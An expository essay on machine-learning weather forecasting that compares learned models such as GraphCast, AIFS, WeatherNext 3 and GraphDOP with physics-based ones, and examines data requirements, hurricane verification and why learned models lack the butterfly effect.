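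In practice the theorem helps much less with the weather. It assumes perfect measurements, but a gust's effect on the large-scale wind may be far smaller than the error of any instrument. The list also grows with D, and even with a perfect list we would still have to learn from examples what happens next. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, stress that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with D whether or not we use Takens's method. This growth was the main reason to think that nobody could forecast the weather from past data alone.

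### Why forecasting from past data looked hopeless

Until the First World War, forecasters relied largely on their memory of similar weather maps. Lorenz tested this approach systematically in 1969. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021) describes his archive, which contained the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the northern hemisphere, twice a day for five years, or some 3,650 states. Lorenz searched it for analogues, pairs of states that closely resemble each other, and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

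A toy calculation shows why. Suppose that a state consists of independent quantities, each equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, and that we want a past state that matches today's to about one tenth of the range. With one quantity, about one past state in ten will match. With two quantities it is one in a hundred, and with 30 it is one in 10^30. In general the number of past states required is roughly

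M ≈ (L/ε)^D

where L is the range, ε the mismatch we will accept and D the number of independent quantities. For a 95% chance of at least one match we need about three times as many. Extra data barely helps. Turning the formula round, the best match among M states misses by about M^(−1/D) of the range. With 30 quantities and 54,000 states, about as many as the small version of GraphCast learned from, the miss is about 70% of the range. A thousand times more data would reduce it to 55%.

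The best-known estimate for the real atmosphere, made by the meteorologist Huug van den Dool in 1994, is that it would take about 10^30 years for two weather patterns over an area as large as the northern hemisphere to match within observational error. (The toy case gives the same power of ten only because of the numbers chosen for it, and it counts samples, not years.) According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, close matches are unlikely unless forecasters consider only one variable within a radius of about 1,000 kilometres, or three or fewer independent quantities. Even for El Niño, where forecasters look for similar years instead of similar days, *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article from the US agency NOAA, reports a large spread among the outcomes of the six most similar past cases.

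The search is long because of the attractor's dimension, not because of chaos. Cecconi and colleagues note that the same formula applies to a chain of oscillators that never behave chaotically. They also ran a chaotic system that Lorenz devised as a simplified model of weather around a circle of latitude. At the settings they used, its attractor happened to have a dimension of about 3.1 with 21 variables and 6.6 with 20. With 21 variables, 100 past states were enough to find a match within 1% of the attractor's size, but with 20, even ten million were too few.

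Forecasting from matches could still work if the large scales have a lower dimension than the whole system. To test this, Cecconi and colleagues added small, fast variables to the caricature, for a total of 50. The attractor had a dimension of about 10 when they required very close matches, but only about 3 when they accepted mismatches larger than the small variables. These looser matches were good enough to forecast the large variables, in which errors should also grow about ten times more slowly.

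Tides are a real example of prediction without the small scales. Nobody in the nineteenth century could solve the equations for water moving along an actual coastline, but Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted harbour levels well by adding together 10 or 20 regular oscillations, whose sizes they worked out from the harbour's past records. Seawater is full of small-scale turbulence, yet later studies of tidal records found an effective dimension between 3 and 4. The method did use some physics, because the frequencies of the oscillations came from the known motions of the moon and sun.

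### Why a network can learn from less data

A forecaster who searches for analogues copies what followed the most similar past state and ignores the rest of the archive, while one who fits a function uses all of it. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is exactly a weighted sum of 30 quantities that we can measure today, plus a constant. To find a past day that matches today on every quantity to within a tenth of its range, we would need about 10^30 past days. Knowing in advance that the rule is a weighted sum reduces this to 31 suitably varied days, because 31 equations determine the 30 weights and the constant.

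A weighted sum cannot forecast the weather, but a network can use the looser assumption that the rule governing how states evolve is smooth, so what followed one state is informative about states some distance away. Forecasters who still use analogues have moved in this direction. Platzer and colleagues describe methods that fit a straight-line relationship between a few tens of similar past states and what followed them, which recovers how small changes in the state affect the outcome. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the success of learned weather models partly to fitting one smooth function to the whole archive. They also think that coarse-graining reduces the data needed, because errors grow more slowly without the small scales, and that networks can learn about one region from similar events in another.

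Cecconi and colleagues were pessimistic about such alternatives in 2012, arguing that the problem affects every method that depends on how often sequences of states recur. They also cited a proof that recovering a system's equations from data is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the atmosphere may be easier than the worst case, and networks have since learned to forecast it from about 40 years of data. The 10^30-year estimate applies to finding near-identical weather, not to learning from data in general. Nobody yet has a theory of how much data a network needs to reach a given accuracy.

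Smoothness helps less outside the range of the data. In the weighted-sum example, the fitted rule works everywhere only because we assumed that the true rule has the same form everywhere. Many smooth functions agree closely on all the weather since 1979 but differ on weather that has never occurred.

### Correlations that held in the record

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) argues that emulators learn "correlations which they assume persist" rather than learning physics and then applying it. Emulators are learned models that reproduce the behaviour of a physics-based model or a reanalysis, often over long periods. They work well in the domain they were built for, but respond in very different and mostly unreliable ways when researchers raise ocean temperatures everywhere. Schmidt finds this unsurprising, given what emulators learn.

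Schmidt's example is persistence, the forecast that conditions will stay as they are. It is right most of the time, so a network trained on ERA5 will rely on it. If the ocean suddenly warms, a physics-based model warms in response, while the network follows persistence.

A simplified case shows how this can happen without any flaw in the training. Suppose the air over a stretch of ocean is exactly as warm as the water throughout the record. Under a persistence rule, the air keeps its present temperature. Under a heating rule, the air closes half the gap between its temperature and the water's each day. The rules make identical forecasts while there is no gap, so no amount of such data could show which is correct. But if the water were warmed by 4 degrees overnight, the persistence rule would forecast no change in the air, while the heating rule would forecast a total warming of 2 degrees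 after one day, 3 after two and 3.5 after three. In the real record the air and the water do differ, but if persistence already forecasts well, learning the heating rule may reduce the training error only slightly.

Schmidt's criticism resembles Landgrebe and Smith's warning about data from a different distribution, but it is narrower. Schmidt trusts a physics-based model to get the direction of the response right, and so attributes the problem to the contents of the record rather than to an inability to model the atmosphere. The proposed remedy is to train the networks on runs of physics-based models with sudden, nearly random changes in ocean temperature. Such changes would never happen in reality, but they would break the link between today's air temperature and tomorrow's. Schmidt reports early results suggesting that this helps emulators separate causes from correlations. The networks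 would then learn the response from a model that solves the equations, not from observations. Beucler and colleagues likewise think it infeasible to learn from observations alone how the climate responds to conditions that have not yet occurred.

The two views partly overlap. In Mori and Zwanzig's method, the term for the present state averages over everything the dropped variables might be doing, given the variables we keep. A law for the large scales is therefore partly a summary of how the small scales usually behave. It will still hold in a changed climate if a given temperature and humidity produce the same average amount of rain as before, even though warm, humid days become more common, but it will fail if that relationship depends on something missing from the data. A network can also learn the relationship correctly for the temperatures in its training data and extend it wrongly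 to higher ones.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

Ordinary forecast scores cannot show whether a network has learned large-scale laws or only persistent correlations, because both work on ordinary days. Experiments that change one input and hold the rest fixed are more informative. If a network has learned how the sea heats the air, a sudden warming of the sea should warm the air at about the rate that a physics-based model gives. Little will happen if the network has learned only that the air stays much as it was. Beucler and colleagues make such experiments a minimum requirement for climate models, which must include influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough for researchers to vary each one independently.

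Another test is to forecast weather outside the training record. A network that correctly forecasts a storm stronger than any in its training data must have learned something that extends beyond those storms, perhaps from similar storms elsewhere in the world. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned only correlations, or it may have learned a good law for moderate storms and extended it badly.

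Artificial systems allow a cleaner test of whether predictors need the small scales, because researchers know the true equations and can choose what to leave out. If the large variables follow an approximate law of their own, a network given only those variables should still forecast them well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a two-scale system devised by Lorenz.

Schmidt's proposed training data would show whether the errors come from the networks or from the historical record. Suppose researchers train one emulator on the historical record and another on runs with random ocean temperatures, then test both on a warming pattern found in neither set. If only the emulator trained on random temperatures responds correctly, then networks can learn the physical response, but not from the historical record. If both fail, the case that networks only extend past correlations becomes much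 stronger.

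## How learned weather models compare with physics-based ones

Landgrebe and Smith imply that a network trained on the output of a complex system should at best approach the accuracy of traditional mathematical models. But in several years of forecasting results, learned weather models have overtaken physics-based ones on many measures, sometimes by a wide margin. The size of the lead depends heavily on which quantity is forecast, which models are compared, and whose data we use to judge them.

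### From GraphCast to daily forecasting

In 2022 Ryan Keisler showed that a network trained on ECMWF's reanalysis could forecast the weather. Google DeepMind presented GraphCast later that year. According to *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025), GraphCast's accuracy appeared comparable with that of the best physics-based models. GraphCast produces a single forecast from each starting state, whereas GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, produces an ensemble of forecasts. At each step, GenCast starts from random noise and refines it repeatedly until it forms a plausible next state of the weather.

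ECMWF then developed its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and became one of the first weather services to use one in daily operations. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that AIFS runs four times a day and forecasts up to 15 days ahead, on a grid of about 30 kilometres with 13 vertical levels. Its ensemble version has one unaltered run and 50 members that start from the same slightly altered states as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This makes the two ensembles unusually easy to compare, because they differ mainly in how they compute the forecast from those states.

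Hahner and Zampieri (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, extended AIFS to waves, sea ice and the surface of the ocean. For nearly all the marine quantities they evaluated, the extended model gained about a day over physics-based models, so its six-day forecasts were roughly as good as their five-day forecasts. The US weather service also has a learned model, AIGFS.

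### Scores that reward blurring, and scores that do not

Most learned models that give a single forecast are trained to minimise squared error, or something close to it, so they tend to blur storms. For example, a storm might be equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 100 km/h, or to miss it, leaving winds of 20 km/h. A forecast of 60 km/h then has an expected squared error of 1,600, compared with 3,200 for a forecast of 100 km/h.

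Beucler and colleagues point to other design choices that blur the forecast further: long time steps, training over several steps at once, and filters inside the networks. These choices keep long forecasts stable but weaken small features. A model can therefore have the lowest average error and still predict the strongest winds poorly.

Ensemble models can learn from a different score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a large ensemble with members x₁, x₂ and so on, and an observed value y, it is

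CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Lower scores are better. The first term penalises members that are far from what happened, and the second rewards differences between members. If every member gives the blurred forecast of 60 for the town, the first term is 40 and the second is zero, so the score is 40. If half the members forecast 100 and half forecast 20, the first term is still 40 whatever the storm does. But two members picked at random differ by 80 half the time, or by 40 on average. The second term is half that average, so the ensemble of sharp forecasts gets a better score of 40 − 20 = 20.

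This solves only part of the problem, because the score is usually applied to each place separately. Suppose a storm will either hit two neighbouring towns or miss both. An ensemble in which every member hits exactly one town can still score well at each, although every member is wrong about the pair. A flood forecaster who needs the total rain over a river basin would be misled, because the total would vary too little between members.

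The AIFS ensemble and Google's current models are both trained on the CRPS, and *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that this training leaves uncorrected. Some of WeatherNext 3's rain maps contain faint hexagons from the mesh on which the network does its calculations. Its forecasts for weather stations can jump between one six-hour step and the next, and a single ensemble member may be too warm or too cold over the whole globe at once. The researchers write that the training allows the model to "cheat" on how places vary together. These faults largely disappear from the ensemble's medians and probabilities. Rasp and colleagues also scored forecasts of rainfall averaged over larger and larger areas, where such errors should do the most damage, and found no systematic loss of skill.

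### WeatherNext 3 against ECMWF

WeatherNext 3 is Google's most recent global model. It produces 64 forecasts at a time, each 15 days long, with surface weather at a resolution of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres at the equator. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has the same resolution. For the main test, Rasp and colleagues trained the model on data up to the end of 2023 and scored its forecasts for all of 2024 using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

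WeatherNext 3 beat its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, by about 5% on most quantities above the surface, and beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more, when judged against ECMWF's own estimates of the state of the atmosphere. The 5% gain is worth about six hours of extra warning at the same accuracy. Weather forecasts have traditionally improved by about a day per decade, so a six-hour gain would normally take two and a half years, but WeatherNext 3 came out little more than a year after WeatherNext 2. It did worse than WeatherNext 2 on some quantities six hours ahead, though nobody uses those forecasts because they arrive too late.

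Weather stations provide a more independent test. The researchers kept 5% of the land stations out of the training data and used them only for testing. At these stations, WeatherNext 3 scored up to 40% better than the physics-based ensemble on air temperature at short lead times. Much of this gain may come from adjusting to local conditions rather than from better forecasting of the atmosphere. WeatherNext 3 had learned from thousands of other stations how local temperatures differ from those on a coarse grid, while the researchers corrected the physics-based forecasts only for altitude. Weather services have used statistics to fit forecasts to local stations for decades, and a physics-based forecast corrected this way would have been a stronger baseline.

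The rainfall results depend even more on which data the forecasts are scored against. Compared with WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble, WeatherNext 3 reduced the CRPS by up to 60% against a NASA satellite product, 30% against US ground radar, and 10% against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 was also trained on the satellite product, so the first figure overstates its improvement. Heavy rain was too rare to score reliably, so the tests by rainfall rate stopped at 4 millimetres in six hours and provide little evidence about floods.

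Rasp and colleagues compared live forecasts from WeatherNext 3 and the AIFS ensemble for six weeks, from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better above the surface in the first week of each forecast. Six weeks in one season is a small sample, and the comparison scored each model against a slightly different version of ECMWF's estimates. Even so, the leading contenders for the best general forecast are now mostly learned models. In the same test, the AIFS ensemble did well against the physics-based ensemble on rain-gauge data.

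### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

These benchmark figures come from the company that built the model. For hurricanes, the US National Hurricane Center provides an independent check by verifying its own forecasts and the models it uses after every season. Its forecasters reconstruct each storm's path and strength once the storm is over, then measure how far each forecast was from the reconstruction. They compare models only at times when all of them produced a forecast, and they adjust late-arriving forecasts to reflect the information forecasters had at the time.

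The center expresses the results as skill relative to a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A model's skill at forecasting a storm's track is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a baseline forecast, which uses only how storms usually behave and how this one has been moving. If the baseline misses by 400 kilometres and the model misses by 100, the model's skill is 75%. A model with negative skill is less accurate than the baseline.

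In 2025 the center used AI-based models in live operations for the first time. The table shows how Google DeepMind's hurricane model performed, with the average of its ensemble as the forecast. The 2025 results come from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 results run to 6 September and come from *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026), which uses figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center.

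| Season | Track | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead | Level with the official forecast at most lead times, behind it at 12 and 96 hours |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better than the official forecast and every other model from two to five days ahead | Best single model up to two days ahead, then behind physics-based hurricane models |
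| Atlantic, eastern and central Pacific, 2026 | Better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days | Level with the official forecast, behind a weighted combination of models |

The eastern Pacific result for 2025 is especially impressive because the official track forecasts there set accuracy records from one to five days ahead, and Google's model beat them over most of that range. The storms were somewhat easier to predict than usual, but that helped every forecaster. In the Atlantic, NOAA, the center's parent agency, ranked the model first for the track of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October as a Category 5 storm. The model's track forecasts were as accurate as the official ones or slightly better, and much better than those of any other individual model.

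The official forecast is a demanding standard, but it isn't independent of Google's model, which the forecasters could consult. Lowry adds that they deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. An evacuation is hard to plan if the forecast swings back and forth every six hours. Google's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii in 2026 did this at first, even though they had the lowest average track error for that storm.

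The physics-based models also varied in accuracy. The main US global model's five-day track error in the 2025 Atlantic season was its highest in 20 years, according to preliminary figures in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), so beating it proves little. ECMWF's physics-based model was mediocre up to three days ahead but close to Google's at four and five days. The season had only 13 storms, and Google's forecasts were missing for the first two. Google's model has now led on track accuracy in two seasons and in more than one ocean, which is stronger evidence of superiority than the thin evidence a single Atlantic season would provide.

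### Intensity on a coarse grid

Models with coarse grids have more difficulty predicting a hurricane's intensity than its track. Large-scale winds steer the storm, and global models represent these well. Its intensity depends on processes around the core that are too small for a coarse grid to resolve, so forecasters have relied on specialised physics-based models with very fine grids.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, needs data only every 28 kilometres. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were about as good as leading models' two-day forecasts, a gain of more than a day. A smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also did well, and the developers say they do not fully understand why. In the referee reports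 that Nature (2026) released with the research paper, one referee described independently testing the model's live forecasts and finding them better than those of existing models for intensity and rapid strengthening.

Part of this comes from the training data. Google's network learned from global weather data and from a record of nearly 5,000 past storms that includes each storm's actual strength. AIFS was not trained on such a record. In 2025 it was about as good as Google's model at predicting where hurricanes would go, but Lowry calls its intensity forecasts "absolutely atrocious", with essentially negative skill. Beucler and colleagues connect this kind of failure to ERA5, in which tropical storms have biased intensities. Hurricanes in ERA5 are too weak, and a network that reproduces ERA5 accurately will reproduce that error.

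This error is easy to reduce. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a small statistical correction for the single-forecast version of AIFS, which cut its intensity error for the 2025 storms to a third in retrospective tests. Beucler and colleagues describe a similar correction to other learned models that recovered much of the skill in forecasting the peak wind and central pressure of Typhoon Saola in 2023. The coarse forecasts evidently contained a good deal of information about how strong the storm would be, even though they did not show a storm of that strength.

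A team at the University at Albany has since run a larger outside test, published in Geophysical Research Letters. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the team compared forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones with observations of 385 tropical cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. The model did better overall than the US government's current hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, and beyond one day it matched professional forecasters. It was at least as reliable as the established tools at predicting rapid intensification, when winds rise by 56 km/h or more within a day, and it gave fewer false alarms.

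The Albany team also found that the model tended to underestimate how strong the most intense storms would become. Its performance varied between oceans, and its ensemble forecasts covered too narrow a range of outcomes. The narrow range matters to anyone who uses an ensemble to plan for the worst. For example, if a range that should contain the true wind speed nine times in ten contains it only seven times in ten, the wind speed falls outside the range three times as often as the forecast implies.

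Rasp and colleagues found the same narrowness in WeatherNext 3, and it was worse than in the model's predecessor for the strength and size of hurricanes. They suspect that the larger network partly memorised the storms in its training data. They also describe a more general cause, which is that a network learns how widely to spread its ensemble from its errors on the training data, but its errors on new weather are larger. To compensate, they switch off random parts of the network when it forecasts, which pushes the ensemble members further apart. This difference in errors is a mild case of the gap between training and use that Landgrebe and Smith warn about. It makes the model overconfident but still useful, and forecasters can measure it and partly correct for it. Storms stronger than any in the training data are a separate and more severe test.

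### How much physics the learned models borrow

A sceptic could argue that learned models owe their success to the physics-based models they outperform. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains how physics gets into the training data. Observations leave large gaps, and data assimilation fills them using relationships between variables that the physics-based model supplies. Suppose a ship reports the air pressure in a part of the ocean where nobody measures the wind. Because the model's equations relate wind to differences in pressure, the resulting reanalysis will include wind values consistent with the reported pressure. A network trained on the reanalysis can then learn the relationship between wind and pressure from values that those equations helped to calculate.

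*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) cites a similar US example, a 2025 study by Sadeghi Tabas and colleagues that trained GraphCast on the output of the US government's assimilation system.

AIFS still depends on ECMWF's physics-based model after training, because without that model it would have no starting states for its forecasts. ECMWF makes these states with a method called 4D-Var, which adjusts an estimate of the atmosphere until a short run of the physics-based model fits the latest observations as closely as possible. In a presentation from ECMWF, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues say that the operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var".

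WeatherNext 3 takes short physics-based forecasts as input. It starts a new forecast every hour, but ECMWF estimates the state of the atmosphere only every six hours. At 14:00, for example, the latest available estimate is from 06:00, while the latest satellite images are from 13:00. The network receives ECMWF's two-hour forecast of the full atmosphere for 08:00 and updates it using the images from 08:00 to 13:00.

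A learned model can still forecast better than the physics-based model used to produce its training data, even from the same starting state, because observations correct the reanalysis at every stage. Suppose the physics-based model forecasts 10 degrees at some place six hours from now, thermometers there then read 12, and the reanalysis combines the two to give 11, which becomes the network's target. If the physics-based model is regularly too cold in such conditions, the network will learn to forecast a warmer temperature than that model would. Over 40 years of data it can learn many such corrections, including for processes that the parameterizations describe badly.

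ECMWF's two ensembles start from states made with the same physics, so any advantage the AIFS ensemble has must come from how it steps the weather forward in time. The scores don't show how much of that method it learned from observations and how much from the model that filled the gaps between them in the reanalysis. Researchers have to train a model without the reanalysis to find out.

### Learning from raw observations

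Besides ECMWF's estimates, WeatherNext 3 learns from satellite images, weather stations, ships, buoys and records of tropical storms. These observations improved its forecasts near the ground, but its temperatures were badly off in the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas, where stations are scarce. To fix this, the developers had to go back to physics-based data. They added 2,000 imaginary stations an hour at random places and filled in their readings from the reanalysis or from ECMWF's estimates.

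Aardvark Weather also starts from observations. Rasp and colleagues place it among the systems that learn to turn observations into an estimate of the whole atmosphere, like the ones ECMWF produces. It therefore doesn't start from a physics-based forecast, but it learned what the atmosphere looks like from physics-based products.

ECMWF has tried a more radical approach, which it calls direct observation prediction. *GraphDOP* (2024) introduced a network that receives only observations and predicts only observations. It uses no reanalysis, nor even a map of the usual climate. Weather satellites measure radiation rather than temperature itself, and the radiation depends on the temperature and moisture of the air below. In a conventional system, physicists supply the formula that relates them. GraphDOP has to learn both this relationship and how the weather develops from years of measurements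 by satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. *Learning from nature* calls it the first global model to learn from observations alone and make skilful forecasts several days ahead.

ECMWF now runs a successor every day as a prototype. According to the centre's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the network reads the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks, building an internal representation of the atmosphere as it goes, and then forecasts what the instruments will record next. One version uses a grid of about 100 kilometres and another a grid of about 30. Both use only part of the available observations, but can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest ones arriving. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *ECMWF Newsletter #186*, give a practical reason for the project besides speed, arguing that even sophisticated assimilation systems fail to extract all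 the information that observations contain.

Even this prototype may not be completely independent of physics, given Beucler and colleagues' reservation about observational products. Some of its wind data, for instance, come from tracking clouds between satellite images. Using these data requires estimating each cloud's height, usually with a forecast of how temperature changes with height. Such inputs contain far less physics than ERA5, in which a model supplies a complete atmosphere. Their physics is used to interpret instrument readings and images, and does not give the network a rule for predicting the weather.

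The observation-only systems have produced skilful forecasts without a reanalysis, but they have not been shown to equal the best forecasts. Rasp and colleagues call the results promising but note that most of the global models are either not yet in operation or coarser than traditional ones. The most accurate learned models still train on physics-based estimates and start their forecasts from them.

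### Forecasting without the equations

Learned models match and often beat physics-based ones without solving the equations of motion when they forecast. This is true of AIFS and WeatherNext 3 as they run today, wherever their training data came from. Meteorologists had put the most effort since 1950 into solving those equations, and on Landgrebe and Smith's view, this is where a network should have had the least to add.

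These models learned from records produced partly with the physical equations, so they did not learn the weather independently of those equations. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore argue that the winning system is a traditional mathematical model with a network attached, which would be a fair description of the models with the best scores. But this does not support the claim that networks cannot go beyond traditional models, because many forecasts improved when forecasters replaced the existing model's forecasting step with a learned one.

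GraphDOP, which learns from observations alone, produced skilful forecasts for several days ahead. This is further evidence that learned models can forecast without the physical relationships in ERA5. Observation-only systems are still less accurate than AIFS. They may lack something that only equations can supply, or the gap may exist because they use a small share of the available observations and researchers have worked on them for only a short time. The first explanation would be more likely if a system used all the observations and still fell short of AIFS.

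These scores don't show what happens inside the networks. A model that forecasts without being given the equations could still have learned something equivalent to them, in which case it would be modelling the mechanism.

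## Why learned models forecast well while missing the butterfly effect

Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the atmosphere's smallest motions spread to larger and larger scales until they spoil the whole forecast. Learned models have almost no data on the smallest motions, yet they forecast the large scales about as well as physics-based models or better. Researchers have found that errors inside learned models do not grow the way Lorenz described, which may partly explain why their forecasts are good.

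### Tiny errors in learned and physics-based models

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, an early learned model from Huawei, by making very small changes to its starting state and measuring how fast the forecasts moved apart. Such small differences grow very fast at first in physics-based models, but they grew slowly from the start in Pangu-Weather. When the changes were as large as the errors in real starting states, Pangu-Weather behaved much like a physics-based model.

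Pangu-Weather might have been a special case, so Selz and Craig extended the test to six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They added GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, the very large model Aurora, and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for everything smaller. For comparison, they ran ICON, a German physics-based model, on grids from 80 kilometres down to 2.5, the finest of which can simulate thunderstorms directly. Every run began on 26 June 2021, during strong thunderstorms over North America. Selz and Craig took five starting states whose differences matched ECMWF's estimates of the uncertainty, and shrank those differences to a thousandth of their size.

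The spread of the five forecasts was measured by the variance of the wind at a height of about nine kilometres. In the finest version of ICON, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, which means that the differences in wind grew about 300-fold. After two days, the variance was doubling only once a day, a rate equivalent to 1.4-fold growth in 12 hours.

Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed only the slow growth. The other four learned models showed some fast growth, but it came from numerical noise. These models normally run on graphics processors, which do arithmetic less precisely than ordinary processors, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny differences under study. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, the fast growth disappeared. The differences caused by the noise were also scattered evenly over the map, whereas in ICON the forecasts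 first diverged where it was raining.

Selz and Craig also varied the size of the starting differences and timed how long the variance took to reach a quarter of its maximum. In ICON, each halving of the differences added about the same amount of time until they were down to about a tenth of the uncertainty in real starting states. Below that, each halving added less than the one before, and the forecast range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each halving added the same amount of time down to the smallest differences tested. Both learned models are chaotic and have the same kind of sensitive dependence as Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963, but they lack the butterfly effect.

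Selz and Craig attribute the difference to the training data. The recorded states differ from the true weather by about a thousand times as much as the test states differed from one another, so two nearly identical records may stand for noticeably different weather. A network can do no better than predict the average of what followed such records, and that average is nearly the same for both. Blurred output does not explain the difference, because ICON on its 80-kilometre grid produces weather about as smooth as that of the learned models and still has fast initial growth.

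Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. Its output is a complete record of a simulated atmosphere, with no observation errors. PlaSim shows the fast growth, but networks trained on 40 years of its output do not, so errors in the record cannot be the whole explanation. They propose that coarse-graining is the cause. The width of the grid probably matters less here than other kinds of coarse-graining, because the networks used the same horizontal grid as PlaSim. But PlaSim computes a new state every 20 minutes, while the networks learned from states 6 or 24 hours apart, with some variables missing.

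### Predicting the past

The design of a learned weather model does not specify a direction of time, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a second network on ERA5 with the inputs and outputs swapped. It received today's weather and returned yesterday's, and they could go further into the past by feeding each result back in. They trained the networks on data up to 2018 and tested them on 2020 and 2021. The anomaly correlation for the 500-millibar height stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days in forecasts and 6.5 days in predictions of the past.

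A physics-based model cannot run backwards in time. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, so a program that solves the equations backwards must rebuild those differences from tiny remnants. Heat in a metal rod is a simple example. Suppose conduction shrinks a temperature ripple to a tenth of its height in an hour. The decay rate is inversely proportional to the square of the ripple's length, so in the same hour a ripple half as long shrinks by a factor of 10^4, and one a quarter as long by a factor of 10^16. In reverse, the ripples grow by the same factors. A computer that stores 16 digits makes rounding errors of about one part in 10^16, so after one hour in reverse, the errors in the shortest ripple are as large as the temperature differences themselves.

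Chaos adds to the problem. Lorenz's three-variable model stretches small errors in one direction at a rate of 0.91 and squeezes them in another at a rate of 14.57. Running the model backward in time turns the squeezing into stretching, so errors grow 16 times faster than in a forecast and push the solution away from the states the system visits.

The network avoids these problems because it estimates which earlier state most plausibly came before the present one, rather than solving equations backwards, and it was trained only on states that the atmosphere really reached. Coarse-graining makes the task easier by removing the small motions that friction destroys fastest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere. The past is still consistently harder to predict than the future, so the learned system is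 not fully reversible. The gap is widest in the tropics, where rain and heating make the weather least reversible. For the east–west wind about ten kilometres up, useful skill lasts 1.9 times as long forwards as backwards in the tropics, compared with about 1.4 times in the middle latitudes.

### Twelve networks and a miniature atmosphere

No archive contains every gust, so researchers cannot retrain a weather model on the whole atmosphere to see what changes. They can do so with the Lorenz 96 system, a caricature of weather around a circle of latitude. The version that Hassanzadeh and colleagues used has 8 slow variables, X₁ to X₈, which stand for the large-scale weather. Each has 32 fast variables attached to it, Y₁ to Y₃₂, for 256 in total. With their settings, the equations are

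dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Y₁ + … + Y₃₂)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

In each equation, the product term describes how neighbouring variables affect one another. The next term is friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables. The constant 20 keeps the system moving, and the last term in each equation couples the two scales. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

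Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks on this system, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. In each group, three networks received only the slow variables and three received all 264, with steps equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. All 12 had the same hidden layers and learned from nine million examples, but the researchers tuned each network's training settings separately.

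The network with only the slow variables and the longest step most resembles a real learned weather model, and it behaved like one. It forecast well, its counterpart could predict the past, and neither had a butterfly effect. With all the variables and the shortest step, the results were much more like the true equations. Small errors grew faster than large ones, and predictions of the past soon blew up. But the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

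This result also counts against the idea that learned models miss the butterfly effect because their training rewards blurred forecasts. The researchers trained all 12 networks on squared error, but whether the networks reproduced the butterfly effect depended on the data.

The table compares the forecasting networks with the true equations, using figures from Hassanzadeh and colleagues. The growth rates are for very small errors, as seen in the slow variables. The doubling times are calculated from those rates.

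| System | Step | Error in slow variables after one step | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 36 minutes | – | 21.9 | 3.8 hours |
| Network with all variables | 36 minutes | 0.038 | 26.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Network with slow variables only | 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only | 6 hours | 0.048 | 2.81 | 30 hours |

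Without the fast variables, errors grow about one-eighth as fast as under the true equations. The number of steps cannot explain this, because the growth rates of the two networks with 36-minute steps differ almost as much as those of any pair in the table. The contents of the training data must have changed the growth rate.

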